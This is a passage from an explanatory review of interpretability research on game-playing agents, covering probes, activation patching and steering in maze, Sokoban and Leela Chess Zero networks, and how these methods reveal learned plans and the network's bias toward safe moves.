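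Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Rainbow, a more powerful descendant of DQN, on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained it on each game's default mode, froze the early layers and trained new later layers on other modes built into the original cartridges. Transfer generally succeeded, while frozen layers with random weights usually prevented the agent from learning at all. Complexity reduction was high again, but dynamics awareness fell during training in Space Invaders and Breakout, so the pattern from the maze does not always hold.

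In Freeway, the frozen layers helped even in modes with heavier traffic, different speeds and trucks. Atari agents often do badly when researchers alter a game and test them without further training. Both results can hold because an agent's early layers can be reusable even if the policy built on them is brittle.

### Recognition regret and decision regret

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They divide an agent into a recognition part ρ, which turns the image into features, and a decision part π, which turns the features into an action. If V is the expected return, they define

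recognition regret = (best V with any ρ and π) − (best V with this ρ and any π)

decision regret = (best V with this ρ and any π) − (V of this agent)

Decision regret and recognition regret add up to the agent's total regret. The researchers measure both in an altered environment by comparing three scores. Suppose the original agent scores 0.1, the same agent scores 0.4 after they retrain only its decision layers, and a new agent trained entirely in the altered environment scores 1. The decision regret is then 0.3 and the recognition regret is 0.6.

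They tested this in a small maze where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. In training, the door was red at the north end of a wall, green in the centre and blue at the south end, so its colour revealed its position. In the test, the key and the door were always grey. They also built a version of Pong that always unfolded in the same way and had a frame counter on the screen, so that an agent could learn to time its moves by the counter. In the test, the game started after a random delay that the counter didn't register. They hid parts of the image from some of the agents to control which features they could learn:

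| Test | What the agent could see | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a grey door | Everything | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze with a grey door | The colour, but not which door was real | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Maze with a grey door | The door, but not its colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong with a delayed start | Everything | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
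| Pong with a delayed start | Only the counter | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |

All these agents performed almost perfectly in training. An agent that saw only the counter had no information about the ball, and retraining its decision layers could not make up for that. Hüyük and colleagues call such features under-specific. The Pong agent that saw everything had about a third less total regret, nearly all of it decision regret. Its features contained almost everything it needed to play from a new starting point, but its decision layers had not learned to do so. The researchers call these features over-specific because they include irrelevant details along with what matters.

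The division is less clear in the maze, where results varied widely between runs. A low recognition regret also doesn't prove that the original training taught the network to recognise the ball, since untrained layers might pass on enough of the image for new decision layers to learn from. Wang and colleagues' control with random weights would settle this. But the Pong result shows that two agents can fail the same test for different reasons, so that one needs better features and the other needs experience that teaches it to use the features it has.

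### Available or used

Researchers could apply the same approach to the agent that ran past the coin by freezing its early layers and retraining the rest on levels with the coin in random places. If it learned to collect the coin much faster than an agent with random frozen layers, the frozen layers probably already encoded the coin's position in a usable form. We still wouldn't know whether the original policy used that information, because retraining replaces the layers that would have used it.

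A probe has the same limitation, since it also adds a readout that the agent never had. Even with good controls, a successful probe shows only that a variable is available to later layers. A saliency map uses the agent's own output, so it can show that something in a region of the screen affects the choice of action, but it doesn't identify the variable. If the map highlights the ball, the network may be responding to the ball's height, speed or mere presence.

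To find out which variable a policy uses, researchers have to keep the agent's own later layers and change what those layers receive. Hilton and colleagues did this when they removed the buzzsaw feature and counted the agent's deaths. The edit had an effect they could predict and left the agent's other abilities almost intact. This is much stronger evidence that the policy uses the feature than the feature's appearance on a saliency map.

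## Changing activations inside maze and Sokoban agents

Researchers can remove a feature from a network, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaws, but they can also rewrite the information in the network, for instance so that its activity indicates cheese where there is none. If the policy uses that information, the agent should then act as though the world, or its own plan, had changed to match. The edit is unlikely to cause such a specific change in behaviour by accident.

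### How to edit a network's activity

The most common edit adds a vector:

g′ = g + α·w

Here g is the list of activations at some point in the network, w is a direction that stands for some value of a variable, and α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers often take w from the weights of a probe. They can also set a channel to zero to remove its information, or resample it, which means replacing its activations with ones recorded in a different situation.

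The corridor agent that follows the lamp shows what these edits can reveal. Its two units were lamp + food and lamp − food, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and it turns right if the sum of the units is positive. Suppose the lamp and the food are both on the left:

| Edit | Vector added | Units after the edit | Sum | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2 and 0 | −2 | left |
| Rewrite the food as "right" | +2 and −2 | 0 and −2 | −2 | left |
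| Rewrite the lamp as "right" | +2 and +2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | right |

A probe can read the side of the food perfectly from these units, but rewriting that information doesn't change the agent's turn, while rewriting the information about the lamp does. However, a third of all vectors of the same length as the lamp edit would also make this agent turn right, because they point in roughly the same direction. Researchers therefore need to repeat an edit with random vectors of the same length and check that these work less often.

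### Cheese channels in a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the agents that Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In this agent's training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 area in the upper right corner. That small amount of variation seems to have mattered, because this agent often pursued cheese far from the corner, while agents trained with the cheese in the corner square or in a 2 × 2 area there did not.

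Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how soon the agent can get there. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A single rule that nearby cheese attracts the agent more than distant cheese would produce the same choices, so "several goals" is best read as a description of the behaviour.

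Mini and colleagues then looked for a representation of the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the image. They inspected these maps and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from another maze. The agent's most probable action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

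The 11 per cent suggests that these channels carry information about more than the cheese, as does a comparison over every open square in 30 mazes. Resampling the cheese channels from another maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average if the cheese was in a random place in that maze, and by 0.88 per cent if it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively, so the position of the cheese made no clear difference.

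Mini and colleagues also wrote cheese into mazes that had none. They set a single number in one channel to a high value, out of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, and the agent often headed for the corresponding place. To measure how well this worked, they calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities of the n moves that lead directly to the target. The average score in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are less impressive than they look. With a score of 0.647, the agent has only about a 1 per cent chance of making ten correct moves in a row, though it may stray and still arrive.

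The edits worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the corner. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and usually had the same result as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, so the vector seems to represent cheese at a particular place rather than a general attraction to cheese. That would also explain why adding it did nothing, since the network had already registered the cheese.

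The agent therefore encodes and uses the position of the cheese, but other factors override it in some situations. We could not have learned this from its behaviour alone.

### Sokoban and a network that might plan

A plan is harder to find inside an agent than a representation of the cheese, because a plan isn't visible on the screen. Researchers have looked for plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the level unsolvable.

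In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a model-free network that plays Sokoban about as well as agents that plan with an explicit world model. It usually has three layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. At every update, a layer calculates the new memory for a square mainly from the squares next to it. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

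DRC agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for the first few steps, which gives the network extra ticks. We would expect this of an agent that plans, but some other mechanism might produce the same benefit. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the activations of a DRC agent that solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions partly on that basis.

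### Probing for a plan and watching it form

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, in the form of two concepts:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

For example, if the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up, the box push directions along the route are right, right and up. Both concepts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended.

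They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers that a layer's memory holds for a single square. These probes did far better than probes given the original board. Adding the memory for the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests the network stores each part of the plan at the matching position in its memory.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes that used the network's memory for every square to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that used the original board. If the network does store such a list, a linear probe cannot read it.

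Bush and colleagues applied the square-by-square probes at successive ticks and watched the plan develop as a map of arrows. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's own way. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five levels they show. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples illustrate what the network can do but not how often it does it.

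A larger test supports the idea that the agent uses the extra ticks to plan backward. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target in the entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing the box at the entrance onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals off the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. If the network plans backward from the far end, it should need more time to discover this problem in a longer corridor, and it did. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

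### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the plan affected the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 it had to push the last box to its target. Each set consisted of 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. These are the success rates, in per cent:

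| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits to layer 3 worked best, and their results differed most from those of random vectors. But random vectors also changed the agent's path surprisingly often. Their success rate in layer 3 had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have diverted the agent in more than half the levels. Random vectors may work because any strong disturbance along the short path makes the network avoid it, leaving only the long path. The layer 3 results for the box's route are more convincing, because random vectors almost never changed it.

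Another experiment makes it harder to attribute the results to disruption, because damage to a network might make an agent abandon a short route but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could seal off by mistake. Without waiting steps, the agent solved none of them. When the researchers added the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor to the memory of the entrance square, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. It pushed the box out of the way instead of into the entrance, although they had edited only the plan for the agent's own movement and not the plan for the box.

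### How the plan grows

The probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how another DRC agent, trained on 10 × 10 boards with a border of walls, constructs its plans. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels and found 59 "path channels", which represent future movements. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, high activity at a square means a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

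Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights that connect these channels. A plan develops as follows:

1. The weights that process the image create activity next to the boxes and targets, which starts short pieces of path.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker weights copy it into a channel for a different direction, which produces a turn. Paths therefore tend to run straight until something stops them.
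3. Walls create negative activity. The weights that extend a path also carry this negative activity back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow from an earlier point.
4. If a square has activity for two directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they removed the connections between the channels for pushing down and pushing right, two equally good routes both stayed active and the network didn't settle on one.

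They also tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. Before each move, they set the stored values of these channels to zero and let the network recalculate them from the current screen. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels could explain part of this difference, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

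Editing the channels directly also gave better control than editing with probes. In 10,000 situations from ordinary levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing with a probe for box movements succeeded in 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They suggest that the probes also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures for the agent's movements are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included situations where it was.

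One experiment revealed a shortcut in the agent's planning. The agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. This could be because the network compares their lengths, or because plans grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one tends to be complete sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two cues by starting the network with two nearly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one, which had stronger activity. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network therefore doesn't seem to compare lengths. This was a cue-conflict test applied to the network's plan instead of the screen, and it required knowing where the network stored its plans.

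### From a 10 × 10 board to a 40 × 40 one

If the network builds plans by applying the same few rules at every square, those rules should also work on larger boards. The agent did solve a 20 × 20 level in which it had to abandon a dead end, but it failed on 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions of the same level. Maps of its activity showed that it failed because the signal faded as the path got longer, and the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares.

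Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this without further training by multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by a constant. The agent then solved the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the agent solved the level with 1.2, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity elsewhere on the board.

A simplified calculation shows why the size of the constant matters. Suppose each square of a path has 0.85 times the activity of the one before. After 30 squares, less than 1 per cent of the signal is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the ratio to 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. With a multiplier of 1.4, the ratio is 1.19, and the signal would grow about 185-fold over 30 squares if the network didn't cap it. Activity would then be near its maximum in many places, and the network could have trouble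 erasing a bad path.

This result is strong evidence that the network had learned general rules for extending and pruning a path. Once the signal was strong enough, the rules worked on a board with 16 times the area of the training boards. If the agent had memorised solutions to 10 × 10 levels, multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 could not have produced a solution to a 40 × 40 level. Unlike with KataGo, the researchers could identify the method in the weights and repair the fault.

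But the network's designers built in some of this generality. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so it could hardly have learned to extend paths differently in the middle of the board and near the edge. The test also left out the agent's final layers, which accept only 10 × 10 boards. The researchers replaced them with a small probe that predicts the agent's next action with 77.9 per cent accuracy. Even with the repair, the plan faded on much larger levels.

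Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more agents trained from different seeds, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run. They still can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

### Unnatural activity and convenient grids

An edit can put a network into a state that no real level would produce. If the agent then fails to respond as predicted, it may have broken down. Bush and colleagues found that success rates fell when they made their vectors too strong, and they give such unrealistic states as the likely reason. A successful edit can also mislead, because the unusual activity might affect the agent's actions through a route that the agent doesn't use in normal play.

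Resampling reduces this problem because each channel then contains activity from a real situation, although the combination of channels may still be new. Another check is whether the rest of the plan changes sensibly. After Bush and colleagues edited a few squares, their probes showed arrows along the whole of the long route. The researchers had just added the probe's own vectors to the edited squares, so the arrows there are weak evidence, but the network must have produced the arrows on the other squares itself.

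Most of Bush and colleagues' interventions also took place in handmade levels that offered two clear alternatives, so a success rate of 98.8 per cent may not carry over to a crowded ordinary level. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels when they tried to change single actions, but they tested control over the next move, not a whole route.

Finally, the maze and Sokoban networks have channels laid out like the game board, so a researcher can see the cheese or a planned path just by looking at a channel. Many other agents have a memory with no such layout. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of Sokoban network and preliminary signs of it in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but both games are also played on grids.

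### Recurrent policies without a map

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents whose memory, or hidden state, is a plain list of numbers. Some navigated mazes, seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them, and others played Procgen games. Each agent attempted the same level several times in a row. It returned to the start after each attempt but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had found out in earlier attempts.

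Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state went through the same closed loop on every attempt. Li and colleagues tested the stability of these loops by making a tiny change to the agent's state and measuring the distance d between the original and altered runs at each step. They then calculated

λ = average of log(d at the next step / d at this step)

If the distance shrinks by 10 per cent at every step, λ is log 0.9, or about −0.11. λ was negative for the trained agents, so their runs converged, and positive for untrained networks. In two Procgen games with many moving enemies or fish, larger disturbances took much longer to die away.

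The loops are mostly to be expected. An agent that repeats the same route sees the same things in the same order, and Li and colleagues prove that a network in which small differences shrink will settle into a loop when its input repeats. The arrangement of the loops is more informative. Similar routes had similar loops, and in one set of mazes the distance between two routes had a correlation of 0.95 with the distance between their loops. In the Procgen game Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for one type of network and 0.75 for another.

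To test whether the agents used this structure, Li and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that varied most closely with the shape of the route. They then gave maze agents different hidden states at the start of an episode and measured how long each agent took to settle on the best route:

| Hidden state at the start | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|
| Blank | 250 |
| Copied from an agent that had already settled | 50 |
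| Copied, with everything except the route directions randomised | 50 |
| Copied, with only the route directions randomised | 250 |

The last two rows are controls for each other. Randomising most of the hidden state did not hurt performance as long as the route directions were kept, and keeping the rest of the state did not help without them. The agents therefore used the information in those directions, even though looking at individual units would not have revealed it.

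We can't tell from this experiment whether the information describes the maze or only a sequence of moves that works in it. Researchers could test this by copying a hidden state into a maze with the goal in the same place but different walls. An agent whose hidden state encodes the goal's position should look for a way around the new walls, while one that has stored only a sequence of moves should run into them.

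## Chess: a network that finds the right move and plays another

Researchers have found a chess network that can work out a winning continuation and then play a different move, whereas the Sokoban agents generally carried out the plans found in their networks. The chess network belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like KataGo, Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. Most of the experiments below leave out the search and use only the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

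### A network trained to imitate a search

Leela's training games come from self-play with the search switched on. The search visits one continuation after another, each time following the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c sets how much the search explores. Training then adjusts the policy network to match each move's share of the visits. If 1,000 visits are split 700, 200 and 100 among three moves, the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Winning and losing affect the policy indirectly, through the value estimates that guide the search.

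The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. The final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so researchers have a good idea of where to look for information about a future move.

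### Activation patching on one puzzle

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the policy network considers future moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens a line to the black king, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players' turns. A player who doesn't foresee the checkmate has little reason to give up the knight.

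Activation patching is another name for the resampling used in the maze experiments, applied here to one square at a time. For this puzzle it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on a position that differs only at h6, and store the activations. A piece on h6 would block the rook's check, so the sacrifice would no longer work.
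3. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the stored ones.
4. Record how far the probability of the knight move falls, then repeat for other squares and layers.

In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, because the two positions differ only on that square. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, and in the late layers, so does g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. Since h4 is the same in both positions, its effect must come from information the network has moved there.

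The method depends on changing the position in a way that affects Leela but that a weaker network mostly does not detect. Even a crude rule of thumb would register the problem if the researchers put a black pawn where it attacks g6. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position and filtered them using a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but barely lowered the weak network's, then picked the one that altered the weak network's output least.

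They selected the puzzles in a similar way. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, they kept the roughly 22,500 in which the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55.

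To convert these figures, note that subtracting 1.88 from the log odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1, which become 0.15, or a probability of 0.15 / 1.15 = 13 per cent. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability before patching | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |
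| 99% | 98% | 94% |

The researchers then looked for how this information reaches the first move. An attention head has a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one square to the other. The most important head, in layer 12, often carried information from the third move's destination square back to the first's. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so the network probably has other routes too.

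Other heads follow how a particular piece moves, linking a square to those a knight or rook could reach from it. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after reaching that square.

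Finally, a probe given the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. This accuracy is possible only because each puzzle has a single best line and Leela solves them all.

These results apply to hard puzzles that Leela solves. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or what happens when it fails. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

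*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though how much depended heavily on the pattern of captures. A probe could predict the seventh move better than chance, but not well. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, so it seems to consider more than one line. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

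### Reading out a move at every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked what happens to a solution after the network has found it. They adapted the logit lens, a method from language-model research that reads an answer from a network's intermediate layers. They ran the network up to a chosen layer, left out everything later layers would add, and passed the result to the part that normally produces the move probabilities. This gave them a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

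The moves read out in this way get better with depth. In a tournament between layers, always playing the top move gave an Elo rating (the standard chess rating) of 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The last layer therefore adds about 600 Elo, and a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score only about 3 per cent. The early ratings may understate what those layers contain, because the output stage was trained to read only the final layer.

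In some puzzles, however, a middle layer gives the right move and the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficulty, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to give each of its later moves in the solution a probability above 50 per cent once the first move had been played for it. Forgotten puzzles are rarer in a general set of 10,000, where the network solves 88.6 per cent and the paper's figures imply that about 450 are forgotten.

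Two examples show how abruptly the solution can disappear. In the first, a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate on the player's next move. In the second, a rook sacrifice wins the opponent's queen. The figures are probabilities in per cent:

| Read out after | Queen sacrifice (right) | Queen to c8 (played) | Rook sacrifice (right) | King to f1 (played) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.1 |
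| Layer 10 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 0.3 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 0.1 | 80.7 | 6.2 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 53.0 |

The first row is a reason for caution, because both sacrifices were already the top move after layer 0, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead. Both are captures, and the early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. A crude rule could therefore produce the right move in a middle layer by luck, especially as the readouts give the network many chances to be right.

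To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar but somewhat weaker results. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes identified that destination with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the first example above, zeroing the single weight in layer 12 cut the queen sacrifice's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

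The most direct test used forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the network still ranked the right move first at layer 13. Zeroing that one weight removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, so in those cases the middle-layer answer did depend on look-ahead. In the other 70 per cent, the information may have taken another route, or a simpler rule may have been enough to keep the move first. The experiments establish that look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles in general, but not that it produced the right answer in every one.

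### A shift towards safe moves

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety, so they measured each layer's preference for several chess concepts with the formula

preference = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

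where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and Δc(m) is how much the move changes a score for the concept. The scores came from hand-written rules in an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of −25. If the probabilities are the other way round, the preference is −5.

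Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this change caused the lost solutions, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's activity, as in the maze experiments. They used positions from ordinary play to find the direction at layer 13 that would increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activity the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

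The network had failed all of those puzzles without steering, so steering could only help. On the general set, which is a fairer test, steering led the network to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 that it had solved before. Random vectors helped much less. But steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than restore lost answers. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps because puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions. The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that it accounts for 71.7 per cent of them.

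Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar hesitation in a newer Leela network by a different method. They broke the network's activity down into thousands of simpler features and tested what each one did. In one position White can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detected it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the hesitation to the network overvaluing defence. This detailed study of one position supports their explanation but does not show how widely it applies.

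### What a wrong move can tell a tester

About 3,900 of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, roughly half of them on the player's second move. In many of these positions, Leela represents the winning line and gives its first move some probability because of it, but plays a different move. Judging the network only by its moves would miss this and suggest that it can't look ahead even to the player's second move. A failure in behaviour therefore doesn't show that a general computation is missing, because the computation could be present but outweighed.

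It is just as risky to infer from the head in layer 12 that Leela will play any short forced checkmate it can represent, because in many of the same puzzles it doesn't. Jenner and colleagues could not have discovered this, because they had excluded every puzzle that Leela failed. To find out how far a computation decides an agent's actions, researchers have to look for it in failures as well as successes. For the Sokoban agents, that would mean checking whether an agent represented a correct plan but didn't follow it in the levels it failed to solve.

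The repair also depends on the type of failure. An agent that can't look ahead needs to learn how, whereas one that looks ahead but discounts the result may need only a small adjustment. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives some evidence of this from the newer Leela network. In 71 per cent of the puzzle positions where the network chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice. After about 2,000 steps of further training by self-play, without any puzzles, it corrected 29 per cent of these near misses, but none of the positions where the right move had started with a probability below 5 per cent.

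### A shortcut or a sensible default

Safety doesn't quite fit the definition of a shortcut, because it is often part of what makes a move right. An exposed king can lose the game, whereas the lamp in the corridor has no influence on where the food is. But when a player can force checkmate, the safety of their own king no longer matters, and a network that still chooses its move for safety fails in the same way as one that relies on a shortcut.

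Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the training objective as the cause of these mistakes by running the search that Leela learned to imitate on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the right move, so it did not share the network's preference for safe moves. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the solution, but they had most likely never come up. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to puzzles where the safe move is wrong.

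The preference is probably useful most of the time. The middle layers produce weak play and often give high probability to attacks that don't work, so a late layer that discounts attacks could prevent many mistakes. A set of puzzles doesn't show this benefit because it contains only positions where the attack succeeds. The late layers can also make a sacrifice more likely. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the probability of the winning knight sacrifice rose from 28 per cent after layer 12 to 88 per cent in the final output, while a quiet rook move fell from 52 per cent to almost nothing.

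The full engine can often correct the error by searching, but the policy network makes it search more to do so. In the search formula, a move with a low P gets few visits until the search finds that its value is high. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine needed more search to solve forgotten puzzles with the final layer's probabilities than with layer 13's. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's probabilities made the search more efficient.

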